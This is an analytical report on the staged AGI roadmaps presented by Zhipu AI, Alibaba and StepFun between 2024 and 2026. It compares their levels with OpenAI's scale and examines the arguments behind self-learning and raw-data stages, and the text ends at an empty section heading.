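# AGI roadmaps presented by Chinese large-model companies

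## Staged roadmaps to AGI and the Chinese companies that present them

A staged roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a company's public account of how it expects AI to reach, step by step, roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, and usually to exceed it. Several Chinese developers of large AI models have presented one since 2024. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology group Alibaba, described three stages in a September 2025 speech. In the full English translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, AI first learns from humans, then assists them and finally surpasses them. Wu placed the present day in the second stage.

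A list like Wu's can classify systems by ability, predict how AI will develop, or set out a research plan. As a classification, it places a system that only converses below one that finishes a task on a computer, which can be useful even if no system ever moves through the stages in order. As a prediction, it can be wrong. Wu expects AI to act on its own in the world before it improves itself, and he would be wrong if the order were different or the last stage never arrived. A company can also use a roadmap to tell staff and investors what it intends to work on, and can drop that plan without anyone having been wrong about AI. Zhang Fan, chief operating officer of the Beijing developer Zhipu AI, used his company's levels as a research plan in December 2024. In the text of his talk published by 量子位 (2024), known in English as QbitAI, he named two projects, GLM-zero and GLM-OS, as attempts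 at the fourth level.

### Terms the roadmaps rely on

The companies build large models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts with *pre-training*, in which the developer feeds the model a huge body of data, mostly text, and has it predict each next token (a word or part of one). If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty. Grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning all improve the predictions, so the model learns them without being taught them separately. Wu said the internet had prepared the way for pre-training by putting nearly all human knowledge into digital form.

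*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own attempts. For a mathematics problem, the model writes many solutions, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This requires a reliable check but no worked solutions. In September 2024 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. According to Futu's *Jieyue Xingchen Jiang Daxin* (2024), Jiang Daxin, who heads the Shanghai start-up StepFun, said reinforcement learning gave o1 its "slow thinking", by which he meant that it reflects, corrects itself and tries another strategy.

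An *agent* is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software, devices or other tools. An agent asked to repair a program might read the code, run a test, look at the error, change a line and run the test again. Some agents use other software through interfaces meant for programs. Zhang Fan described others that operate the screen of a phone, computer or car much as a person would. A *multimodal model* handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Zhang Fan compared text models to the brain, multimodal models to the eyes and agents to the hands.

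AGI has no settled definition, as The Decoder noted in its report on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI defines it as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). Wu defines it as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities. A system could meet Wu's definition but not OpenAI's, because it might match human cognition in tests and still do most paid work badly. OpenAI also requires better-than-human performance, while Wu requires only human-like abilities. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is a system that surpasses humans across most intellectual tasks. Wu also requires that an ASI be able to improve itself.

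### OpenAI's five levels

Zhipu presented its ladder as a response to an American one. OpenAI showed employees a scale of five levels on 9 July 2024, and the news agency Bloomberg reported it two days later, as PYMNTS recounted. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the short definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, and other outlets passed on further detail:

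1. *Chatbots* converse in ordinary language.
2. *Reasoners* solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. *Agents* can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. *Innovators* can aid in invention.
5. *Organizations* can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI put itself at level 1 and close to level 2 at the time. The company might still adjust the levels, ForkLog reported.

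The second-hand versions differ in important ways. Axios describes level 4 as AI that can "aid in invention", whereas The Decoder describes it as AI that makes new inventions. A research assistant would meet only Axios's description. Goldman raised the more basic problem that the scale is meant to track progress towards AGI but does not show where AGI falls on it. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related objection that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although OpenAI reportedly spoke of human-level AI. The objection has some force at level 5, since no single person does the work of a whole organisation. But many well-coordinated copies of a human-level system might do it, and the one-line definition allows that reading.

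Zhang Fan told his audience in December 2024 that OpenAI had published a scale of abilities and that Zhipu had its own understanding of it. Zhipu's version keeps much of OpenAI's lower levels but puts self-learning at level 4, where OpenAI has invention. At the BEYOND Expo in 2025 he stressed agreement instead, and TechNode reported that Zhipu "aligns with this roadmap". Zhipu's levels are therefore better read as a variant of OpenAI's than as an independent forecast.

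### Zhipu, Alibaba and StepFun

Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, dates from 2019. It supplies models to businesses and, by Zhang Fan's account, prefers partnerships with specialists in each industry to building end-user applications itself. Its main models are the GLM family of language models, alongside which Zhipu AI lists models for images, video and speech. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value above HK$52.8 billion (about US$6.8 billion), and TechNode called it the first public company with AGI foundation models as its core business. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to particular uses.)

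Alibaba is far older and larger. It began as an e-commerce business in 1999 and now also rents out computing power through Alibaba Cloud, which Wu also heads. Its models are called Qwen, or Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese. By September 2025 the company had released more than 300 of them for anyone to download, and Wu said they had been downloaded over 600 million times. Alibaba was then carrying out a three-year plan to spend RMB 380 billion (US$52 billion) on AI infrastructure, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025).

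Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice-president, founded StepFun in April 2023. According to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026), the company develops general-purpose models and has placed them in phones and cars through partners such as OPPO and Geely. In *中國版「xAI+特斯拉」來了？*, the journalist 陳 counted 22 StepFun foundation models by January 2026, including Step-2, a trillion-parameter language model. Step 3.5 Flash followed in February.

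StepFun has changed course more visibly than the others. 虎嗅's *阶跃星辰* (2026), a profile on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the company's first three years under Jiang as having an almost academically clear roadmap. After Yin Qi, a co-founder of the image-recognition company Megvii, became chairman in January 2026, the emphasis moved from the technical route to a business that pays for itself. In October StepFun released its own phone at 3,999 yuan, although by its own count its models already ran on more than 42 million phones from other makers. Jiang still runs research, but the stages StepFun presented in 2024 predate this change and may not reflect its current research plan.

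### The announcements in order of date

- **19 September 2024.** Jiang Daxin sets out StepFun's path to AGI at Alibaba's annual Yunqi Conference in Hangzhou, which English sources also call Apsara.
- **December 2024.** Zhang Fan presents Zhipu's five levels at MEET 2025, a conference that QbitAI organises.
- **9 May 2025.** The news site TMTPost publishes a conversation in which Jiang connects multimodal models with a "world model" and AGI; its reporter is Zhang (2025).
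- **2025, at the BEYOND Expo.** Zhang Fan aligns Zhipu with OpenAI's levels.
- **12 September 2025.** Jiang's forecast of three trends in agents, from a talk at the Inclusion Bund Conference, appears in TMTPost's *StepAI CEO Predicts Three Major Trends for AI Agents' Future* (2025).
- **24 September 2025.** Eddie Wu devotes his Apsara keynote to Alibaba's three stages.
- **7 November 2025.** Wu returns to the three stages at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, as Zhang (2025), in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, reported.
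- **8 January 2026.** Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, announces X-Lab, a division for exploratory research in line with the company's long-term AGI roadmap. He does so in an internal letter shortly after the listing.
- **10 January 2026.** Tang and Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Qwen, give keynotes at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu hosts with Tsinghua University.
- **July 2026.** Tang sends staff a memo on what he calls the "Touch High Plan", which puts AGI ahead of short-term sales; The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* summarises its four research directions.
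- **22 September 2026.** Wu gives a new Apsara keynote, in which he suggests that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026).

Wu's speech of September 2025 drew the most attention abroad. A guest columnist for ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, called it the first time that a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. That is true only if start-ups don't count as major companies, because Zhang Fan had spoken of ASI nine months earlier, when he asked how people could label training data for a machine as capable as they were.

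### The limits of the source material

All these announcements are talks, interviews or letters, and the speakers had customers, employees and investors to persuade. In the keynote that set out the three stages, Wu also argued that only five or six giant cloud platforms in the world might be able to meet the coming demand, then presented Alibaba Cloud's services. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, discussed the limits to AI progress in an interview series for the investment platform Xueqiu (relayed in English in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*). Tang's letters were internal but soon reached the press, which he almost certainly expected as chief scientist of a newly listed company.

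The speakers may be sincere, and spending RMB 380 billion suggests that they are serious. But a company that sells computing power has a commercial interest in forecasting a technology that would need enormous amounts of it, so its forecast is weak evidence of when the technology will arrive and better evidence of what the company intends to build.

The wording of these sources is a separate problem, even before translation. QbitAI edited Zhang Fan's talk for print, and its introduction describes the route to AGI as a clear and definite chain. In the talk itself, Zhang calls the path fairly clear and concedes that level 5 has no very definite description yet, so the introduction alone makes Zhipu seem more confident than he was. The text also appears to be a rough transcription. It has "Circle" where Zhang almost certainly meant SQL, a language for querying databases. The AGI-Next summit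 discussion went through more intermediaries. Cyber Zen Heart, an influencer account, released a transcript, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is a shortened English version of it.

Machine translation does more damage. In GMT8 Press' *Ali Wu Yongming* (2025), the headline names Wu (Wu Yongming is his Chinese name), but the text attributes the speech to Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder. Futu's machine-translated account of Jiang's talk, which renders StepFun as "Star Leap", may contain a subtler mistake. In it, Jiang divides the path to AGI into three "parallel stages". If the parts really run in parallel, he was not predicting an order, but one doubtful phrase in a machine translation is not enough to tell whether he was. Human translators also differ, but less seriously. AGI "appears inevitable" in Geopolitechs' version of Wu's keynote and "appears to be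 a certainty" in ChinaTalk's.

Short news reports can also differ on which stage of a roadmap AGI belongs to. TechNode's summary of the September 2025 keynote makes general intelligence Alibaba's first stage. Zhang's report from Wuzhen, six weeks later, gives the name AGI to the middle stage and describes it as already present. In the full translation of the keynote, Wu says that models gain a "generalized intelligence" in the first stage, but he still treats AGI as something to be achieved and calls better coding a necessary step towards it. The reports alone do not show whether Wu changed his mind between September and November or the reporters condensed his remarks differently. The broad order of Alibaba's stages is the same in the full text and both summaries, so an argument can safely rely on it.

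## Zhipu AI's five levels, from language to self-learning

Zhang Fan presented Zhipu's levels in a talk about putting AI to commercial use. He first addressed a question he often heard, whether large models had slowed down or hit a bottleneck, by citing two trends from the previous two years. The industry's models had improved from 60 points to nearly 90 on one benchmark, and Zhipu's lowest price had fallen from 0.5 yuan per thousand tokens to 0.05 yuan per million, a factor of 10,000. He then presented the levels as his account of where this was heading. They take up about a dozen short paragraphs in the text QbitAI (2024) published, and he described some of them in very little detail.

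### The levels of December 2024

Level 1 is language. Zhang said Zhipu had already done very well at this level and that its models could more or less pass the Turing test, in which a person converses in writing and has to judge whether the other party is a human or a machine. He did not say who had run such a test or how long the conversations lasted. A machine that passes for human in a brief conversation may not do so over an hour.

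Level 2 is solving complex problems. Zhang's example was OpenAI's o1, and he compared the change to a move from what psychologists call "System 1" (fast intuition) to "System 2" (slow, deliberate thought). A level 2 model breaks a problem into parts and works through them, rather than giving the answer that comes most readily, as a level 1 model does. He assigned no Zhipu product to this level, but the company's later GLM-Z1, trained with extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic, would belong here.

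Level 3 is tool use. Zhang added it because a hard question often needs fresh information from outside as well as careful thought. Zhipu's earlier method was function calling, in which the model writes a structured request, another program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Asked about tomorrow's weather, for example, the model writes a request to a weather service instead of guessing. Function calling works only where someone has built an interface for programs. Zhipu's newer agent avoided that limit by operating apps through the screen, and Zhang said it could complete tasks of several dozen steps across different apps.

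He did not name the agent in the printed talk, but the description fits AutoGLM, which Zhipu built to control devices through their graphical interfaces. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) calls it the world's first mobile phone agent. (Knowledge Atlas Technology was Zhipu's registered English name in March 2026, and by August it was Z.AI Co.) Whether or not AutoGLM was first, level 3 has the clearest match between an ability and a product that people could use.

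Level 4 is self-learning, and Zhang claimed less for it. GLM-zero and GLM-OS were still only attempts at it, and he did not explain how either would let a model teach itself. GLM-OS may not even belong at this level. In its 2025 results, the company describes an "LLM-OS", an operating system in which the model works out what a user wants, splits long tasks into parts and allocates the computer's resources. If GLM-OS was an early version of that idea, it was an ambitious form of tool use rather than self-learning.

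A Level 5 AI would surpass human ability and investigate ultimate questions such as the laws of science and the origin of the world. Zhang's description leaves unclear whether discovering one new physical law would qualify as Level 5, or whether it would have to be a law that people could not have found themselves.

He added that all these steps had seen at least some progress. Zhipu was therefore working on level 4 while still developing level 3, so the levels are more an order of difficulty than a strict sequence of projects.

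### Why human labels might run out

Zhang gave an argument only for level 4. He asked his audience to take human intelligence as a fixed line and to picture machine intelligence as a curve that rises towards it as people label data. (A label is the answer or rating that a person attaches to a training example.) One day the curve meets the line. How do we label data then, he asked, and where does the machine get more knowledge? Written out, with one premise that he left unstated, the argument runs:

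1. People improve a model by labelling data for it.
2. A label improves the model only if it is better than what the model would have produced anyway.
3. Once the model reaches human level, people have no better labels to give.
4. A model that is to go further must therefore get its knowledge from somewhere else.

The second premise is unstated, but a small calculation shows why it is plausible. Suppose a labeller answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the model answers 70 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 38 per cent of the questions, and the labeller will be right in about 63 per cent of those disagreements, so the labels help on balance. If the model improves to 90 per cent, the labeller will be right in only about 31 per cent of the disagreements, and training on the same person's labels would make the model worse.

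The third premise is weaker, because there is no single "human level". If five labellers are each right 80 per cent of the time, again with unrelated mistakes, their majority vote is right about 94 per cent of the time, so the group can still teach a model that has overtaken each member. Real labellers share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but a model can still pass the average person long before it passes a panel of specialists. Human labels would stop helping in one field at a time, and probably much later in surgery than in general knowledge.

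People can also check answers that they could not have produced, and sometimes no person has to check at all, as Zhipu's own work shows. In his talk at AGI-Next, which ChinaTalk translated in part, Tang Jie recalled that after the company released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users asked it to program a playable version of Plants vs. Zombies from a single sentence, and the result was full of bugs. In response, Tang's team collected many programming environments and trained the model in them with reinforcement learning, alongside some conventional training examples. The environments can run the model's code and return the result, so nobody has to label each attempt.

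Later evidence suggests that this source of improvement was still producing gains by August 2026. Z.AI Co.'s *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) states that GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2 and differs only in a month of additional training on long tasks, much of it reinforcement learning. The company reports that the rate at which the model finished coding jobs rose by more than 50 per cent. It built the test itself, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the improvement is hard to attribute to a bigger model because the number of parameters did not change.

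Zhang's argument is therefore strongest where no automatic check exists. A program can be checked by running it, but a business strategy or a new theory in history may take years to judge, and experts may disagree even then. To improve beyond human level in such fields, a model would need to tell good work from bad without asking a person. The argument establishes this need, but it does not show that a model could judge its own work well enough to learn from it, and it gives no reason why self-learning should have to wait for tool use.

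Zhang Fan's concern differs from the more familiar worry about running out of text. According to Geopolitechs, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told an interviewer that opinions about the main bottleneck had changed. He said many people had first expected better algorithms to lead directly to AGI, but later began to fear that the internet did not hold enough usable data for ever larger models. More text would ease that shortage, but it would do little for Zhang Fan's problem if the people who wrote it knew no more than the model.

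### Tang Jie's layers of thinking

TechNode's report on Zhang Fan's talk at the BEYOND Expo in 2025 did not include self-learning in Zhipu's roadmap. It said the roadmap ran from basic dialogue to "collective intelligence", which is probably a paraphrase of OpenAI's last level, *organizations*. The article also dates OpenAI's scale to 2023, a year too early, so its wording is not very reliable. But if Zhipu had adopted OpenAI's whole scale, invention would have replaced self-learning at level 4.

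At AGI-Next in January 2026, Tang Jie restored self-learning in his own sequence of stages, modelled on how children develop. Children begin by reading and memorising, then learn to reason and do mathematics, and Tang thought large models had followed the same course. According to Deep News' *Zhipu Founder Tang Jie*, models could answer only basic questions in 2020, and in 2021 and 2022 they acquired arithmetic through post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. Tang placed reflection and self-learning after reasoning, as a stage in which a machine keeps criticising its own work and finds out what it could do better. Self-awareness would come next, and then, perhaps one day, consciousness.

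"We've roughly defined these five layers of thinking," he told the audience. He did not number them in the translated text, but he introduced self-learning third, one place lower than in Zhang Fan's version. The change may be older than the talk, since the business site 36Kr had described a Zhipu roadmap from L1 to L5 in August 2025 that also began with pre-trained models.

Tang used "self-awareness" to mean that a machine could explain why it had generated a piece of content, what it is and what its goals are. He acknowledged that many people doubt large models could ever do this and that experts from the leading laboratories disagree, and he described himself as "somewhat supportive". A model can produce a fluent explanation of its behaviour that has little to do with what caused it, so a convincing self-description would be weak evidence of self-awareness and even weaker evidence of consciousness.

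By Tang's own account, the top two layers also seem unnecessary for superhuman ability. He described a computer as having three basic capabilities: representing data and computing on it, programming, and search. It can store more than people can, produce more complex logic and search faster, and Tang thought that combining these might yield a "superintelligence" that exceeds humans in certain areas. That combination doesn't require the machine to know what it is. Zhang Fan's level 5 is therefore different from Tang's fifth layer, and a system could reach the first without the second.

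Tang said current models do not combine sight, sound and touch as people do, which he compared to a disorder of sensory integration. They also remember poorly and cannot keep learning. People have short-term, working and long-term memory, and Tang proposed adding a fourth level, the knowledge that humanity records. He said his own knowledge might count for nothing in a hundred years if nobody could record it on Wikipedia. For 2026 he planned to keep scaling up models while working on new architectures, memory and continual learning, which he thought might make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans".

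Tang wanted better sensory integration mainly so that AI could handle longer tasks. He said that once an AI can carry out long tasks on phones and computers, it will have an occupation (工种, a type of job or trade), so he was describing a worker who does a whole job rather than a tool that helps with parts of it.

### The "Touch High" priorities

Tang's July 2026 memo on the "Touch High Plan" set out four priorities, as summarised by The Standard: long tasks, autonomous agent systems, full self-training and security governance. He wanted AI assistants to become "digital employees" that debate with one another, cooperate, review code and allocate resources. For self-training, he wanted AIs to create new knowledge routinely through self-play, in which models learn by practising with or against each other. For security governance, he wanted safety constraints that would grow stronger as the models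 became more capable.

Three of the four fit Zhang Fan's levels fairly easily. Long tasks and agent systems extend the tool use of level 3, though a large group of digital employees begins to resemble the collective intelligence of 2025. Full self-training corresponds to level 4 and overlaps with level 5, because a system that routinely created new knowledge would already be doing part of what Zhang reserved for the highest level.

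Safety has no level of its own in any of Zhipu's versions. While discussing level 4, Zhang Fan mentioned superalignment, the problem of keeping systems that are more capable than people in line with what people want, but he said only that there had been initial progress. Tang gave safety a more definite place in the company's plans by making it one of four priorities in a staff memo, although that does not require the company to pass a safety test before it attempts the next level.

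The same memo contains another, very short sequence. Tang wrote that AI was moving from perceptual intelligence (seeing and hearing) to cognitive intelligence (understanding and reasoning), and that the next step would be AGI. So in July 2026 he still thought AGI was in the future.

### The capability ladder of August 2026

Zhipu (Z.AI Co.) published the newest version of its roadmap with its half-year results. The company calls it a "capability ladder" and defines the steps by what a customer receives rather than by how the model reasons. It gives a technical threshold for every step after the first and a rough market size for some of the steps.

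| Step | What the model delivers | Threshold for reaching it | Company's market estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A single reply | None | US$100 billion (search) |
| Coding | Code that runs | Results that someone can verify | US$500 billion (software development) |
| Agent | A completed chain of steps | Long-horizon planning and recovery from errors | None given |
| Co-work | Work that a professional can review | Enough reliability that the professional reviews it and does not start again | US$5 trillion (knowledge work) |
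| Autonomous AI | Continuous operation towards long-term goals without supervision | Ability to judge whether its own outputs are correct | None given separately |

The company estimates a further US$30 trillion "in the longer term" from redesigned operating systems and upgrades across industry. It warns that the estimates are its own, that nobody has independently verified them, and that investors should not rely unduly on them.

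The thresholds are the most useful part because a customer can find out whether an accountant reviews an AI's work or redoes it, whereas "self-learning" is hard to observe from outside. The last threshold also relates to Zhang Fan's labelling problem. If a model has no human to check its work, it must judge the work itself, and a model that could do this reliably would also have a source of feedback to learn from. Self-learning no longer appears in the names of the steps, but reaching the last one requires something close to it.

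Zhipu insists that a model can only reach these levels in order, but its own history suggests otherwise. It had released its phone-operating agent by December 2024, yet it dates its proof that models could deliver complete coding projects to the first half of 2026. The order could still hold if a level counts only once the model performs it reliably, which would make the early agent merely an attempt at the third level. But that standard makes Zhipu's claim much harder to disprove, because the company can always say that an early success was not reliable enough to count.

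The step a model has reached also varies by field. In August 2026, Zhipu placed itself between Coding and Co-work. It considered the Coding step complete. It said cybersecurity had entered a trial phase of Co-work, while legal work was still at an early stage.

The same results contain some evidence of progress towards self-learning. Zhipu had begun to train models on filtered and validated long records of agents at work, some of them from models practising with each other. An agent running on GLM-5.3 also helped engineers speed up the software that serves GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model, on Chinese chips. The company says this halved the time needed to develop operators, the small routines that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and that it was the first time such a loop had run internally. The loop made a model cheaper to run but no more capable, and it still involved engineers,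 so it falls well short of a model that teaches itself.

### One ladder or several

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Fan, December 2024 | Language | Complex problem-solving | Tool use | Self-learning | Beyond human ability |
| Zhang Fan, 2025 | Basic dialogue | As OpenAI | As OpenAI | As OpenAI | Collective intelligence |
| Tang Jie, January 2026 | Memorising knowledge | Reasoning | Reflection and self-learning | Self-awareness | Consciousness |
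| Half-year results, August 2026 | Chat | Coding | Agent | Co-work | Autonomous AI |

The four versions agree fairly well on the lower levels, which describe models that already exist. All start with some command of language, and most put a form of reasoning second. They differ on the higher levels, where Zhang Fan's first version sorts AI by ability, Tang's by features of the mind, and the newest by the kind of work the company can sell.

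Zhipu's versions of the levels are separate scales with similar lower levels, and the company can hold all of them without contradicting itself. But a statement that Zhipu has "reached level 4" is unclear unless it specifies the version. The company was already attempting the fourth level in December 2024 and was still working towards the fourth level in August 2026, but the levels had changed in between.

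The definition of AGI also varies. Zhang Peng defines it by behaviour, as average human performance across many abilities. Only what a system does counts under this definition, so Tang's question about self-awareness is irrelevant. Since the average person does not make discoveries in physics, a system could qualify some way below Zhang Fan's level 5. Z.AI Co. sets a far higher standard, which hardly any individual human would meet. It defines AGI as "the sum total of human intelligence" and says it should ultimately be able to produce original knowledge comparable to the theory of relativity.

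Any forecast of AGI depends on which of Zhipu's two definitions is used, because a system with average human abilities might arrive many years before one that matches humanity's combined intellect. In September 2025, Zhang Peng doubted that full ASI, the stage beyond AGI, would arrive by 2030.

### Whether the ladder is there to raise money

Zhipu has needed a great deal of capital, and a sceptic could say that its five levels of AGI exist mainly to attract it. The timing gives this some support, since Zhang Fan presented the levels in December 2024 and the company began formal preparations for a share offering four months later. By the time it listed, it had raised more than RMB 8.36 billion in eight rounds of private investment. It listed in Hong Kong under rules for specialist technology companies because it could not meet the ordinary financial tests.

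The wording of its later reports supports this. In its 2025 results, the company offered the formula "AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale". Better models can do more valuable work, and customers who use them more pay more. But the company gives no unit for the upper bound of intelligence and no way to calculate the result, so the formula can't be used as an equation. The August 2026 ladder goes further by listing trillions of dollars beside its upper steps. The company also says that if a model can't cross a threshold, the business model for that level does not hold. That is sensible to tell investors, but it is an odd way to define progress towards AGI.

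Zhipu, which reports its results as Knowledge Atlas Technology, had research and development costs of RMB 3.18 billion in 2025, more than four times its revenue of RMB 724 million, and lost RMB 4.72 billion. In the first half of 2026, research costs were RMB 2.13 billion, still over twice revenue, although revenue had grown fivefold in a year. Very little of the 2025 spending can have gone into its own equipment, because capital expenditure that year was only about RMB 75 million, down from RMB 462 million in 2024.

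These sums show that Zhipu is serious about building models, but not that it is serious about level 4, since a company that only wanted to sell a good coding assistant would have to pay for much of the same research. Tang's exploratory division, X-Lab, would be better evidence. According to TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI* (2026), its task is to explore new model architectures and "new cognitive paradigms", in hardware as well as software. But TechNode gives no budget or staff numbers, so it is hard to tell whether X-Lab is a real research programme or only an announcement made on the day of the share listing.

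Zhipu's leaders have also made statements that a sales pitch would leave out. Before listing, the company warned prospective investors that AGI was at an early stage and that its realisation was substantially uncertain, but lawyers require such warnings, so they prove little. Tang's remarks at AGI-Next are better evidence, because few people with a new share price to protect would volunteer them. Two days after the shares began trading, he told a public audience that the gap between Chinese and American models might still be widening, because most American models are closed and Chinese developers were comparing themselves in open-source releases that made them feel good.

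The company is less candid about its own past. In August 2026 it claimed that it had not diverted resources to multiple product lines during the industry's boom. Yet in December 2024 Zhang Fan had listed models for language, code, images, video, human-like characters and psychology, as well as agents. The newest ladder makes coding look like a long-planned step, though Zhang's original five levels did not mention it. The change probably has more to do with revenue than with any theory of intelligence. Coding had become the company's main source of income, and its online platform, where developers pay per use of a model, had grown from 26 per cent of revenue in 2025 to 87 per cent in the first half of 2026.

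## Alibaba's three stages towards superintelligence

Eddie Wu's roadmap has broader stages than Zhipu's. Wu's first stage covers both language and reasoning, which Zhang Fan put on separate levels, and the second covers only agents. Unlike Zhang Fan, Wu gave a reason why one stage should lead to the next. He did so in his keynote of 24 September 2025, which Geopolitechs translated in full.

### What each stage does

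Wu summed up the stage of *emergent intelligence* as "learning from humans". Models trained on the digitised record of human knowledge learned first to hold a conversation and work out what a person wants, then more gradually to reason over several steps. He said this had taken AI from high-school to PhD level in about three years.

The ability to use tools moves AI into the stage of *autonomous action*. A person supplies a goal, and the system breaks it into smaller tasks and carries them out through software and physical devices. Wu admitted that the agents of 2025 mostly handled short, standardised jobs. He thought longer ones depended on coding, because an agent that can program can make the tools it lacks. For example, if no existing software can compare a warehouse's stock list with its orders because of their formats, the agent can write a program that does.

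He exaggerated when he said that agents with this skill could "in theory solve infinitely complex problems". A program can only work with the information it has. If nobody recorded why customers returned a product, the agent can't find the reason by writing better code, though it could perhaps ask the customers.

Wu expected agents and robots to outnumber people one day. As they spread through factories, shops and laboratories, they would connect AI to most of the world's data, and that data would make the next stage possible. This is a fairly good reason to put tool use before self-learning, because a model that acts in the world collects experience it could not get from text.

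In the *self-iteration* stage, AI would learn from that experience and surpass people. Wu said this depended on direct access to raw data from the physical world and on self-learning, in which models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data into it and upgrade their own architectures. They would also keep learning while in use, so that "every interaction will act as fine-tuning". The result would be an early form of ASI, after which technology would advance faster than people can imagine.

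Wu gave no dates for the stages and no test for when one ends. He said people define the goals in the second stage but did not say who would define them in the third, which is a large omission because the system redesigns itself in that stage.

### Whether raw data would take AI past people

Wu began his case for raw data by observing that AI had improved fastest in writing, mathematics and coding, where people define the knowledge and express it in text. A model trained on text therefore has the original material in those fields, but in most others it has only people's written accounts of the subject.

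He gave the example of the head of a car company planning next year's model. Such decisions usually follow many rounds of customer surveys and internal discussion, and an AI given the same surveys would have the same limits. Wu said that if the AI could read all the vehicle's underlying data, it could design a far better car than human teams would through discussion. He compared this to autonomous driving, where developers moved from hand-written rules to systems that learn directly from sensor data.

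The argument seems to be this:

1. Human summaries of the physical world leave things out.
2. A model that learns only from the summaries cannot find patterns in what they omit.
3. Some of those patterns matter, and people have not noticed them.
4. A model that is to surpass people must therefore have the raw data.

The premises are plausible. Suppose 60 per cent of owners tell a survey that they want a heated steering wheel, but the cars' records show that only 10 per cent of owners who have one switch it on more than twice in a winter. The records are better evidence of use, and discussing the survey for longer would not reveal the gap.

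The conclusion is a little too strong, since a model might also surpass people by combining more human summaries than any one person has time to read. Another possible explanation for Wu's opening observation is that computers can automatically check many answers in mathematics and coding, which allowed Zhipu to improve its coding models without human labels. Writing fits Wu's explanation better because computers cannot automatically check whether a story is good, so both factors probably matter.

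Even if raw data is necessary, the car example suggests it is not enough. Vehicle records cover only cars the company has already built, driven by people who chose to buy them. They cannot show how drivers would use a feature that does not exist yet, or why a shopper preferred a competitor.

They can also mislead. For example, a safety feature that has no effect might appeal mainly to cautious drivers. Suppose that 1 per cent of cautious drivers and 3 per cent of reckless ones have an accident each year, and that cautious drivers make up 80 per cent of those with the feature and 20 per cent of those without it. The accident rate will then be 1.4 per cent with the feature and 2.6 per cent without, so the feature will appear to prevent almost half of all accidents. Adding records from a million more cars would not correct this error.

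Raw data could help correct this mistake. Speed and braking records would reveal which drivers are cautious much better than a survey would, and the AI could then compare similarly cautious drivers. But vehicles don't record every cause. To find the others, the company would have to experiment, perhaps by sending a software update to a random half of its cars. Wu may have had something like this in mind, since he also said that "AI must continuously interact with the real world". His argument depends on this interaction, which involves much more than access to data.

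Interaction with the physical world can also be slow. Engineers can speed up some battery tests, but they must wait ten years to be certain that a battery lasts that long, however capable the model used to analyse the results. If self-iteration depends on such interaction, much of it may be similarly slow, which is hard to reconcile with the sudden acceleration Wu predicted.

The comparison with autonomous driving has another gap. A system that learns to copy human drivers will drive like them, bad habits included. To drive better, it needs a measure of success, such as fewer collisions, and a way to learn from the results. Success is harder to define for the design of a whole car, because buyers weigh price against safety, comfort and looks. Self-learning is supposed to provide the way to learn, but Wu did not explain how the model would determine that one design was better than another.

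### Where AGI falls

AGI is not one of the three stages in the September keynote. Wu placed the industry in the second stage and expected ASI to emerge from the third, so AGI has to arrive between the two. He said AGI would free people from 80 per cent of routine work, which sounds like an assistant's job and so suggests the second stage. *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives the figure as 80 per cent of existing jobs, a much stronger claim because a job can be mostly routine and still need a person.

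Wu was clearer in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025. Zhang's report described AGI as already present, but in the edited transcript below it, Wu calls the second stage "the transition toward Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" and says the industry is at the very beginning of that stage. AGI is therefore where the second stage leads, and Wu did not claim that anyone had reached it.

His tone had also changed since September. In Hangzhou he had said that the path to ASI was becoming clearer before our eyes. In Wuzhen he said that the outcome of the third stage "remains far in the future". The statements are compatible, since a clear path can still be long, but someone who heard only the first speech would probably expect ASI sooner.

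### Machine thinking and the 2026 keynote

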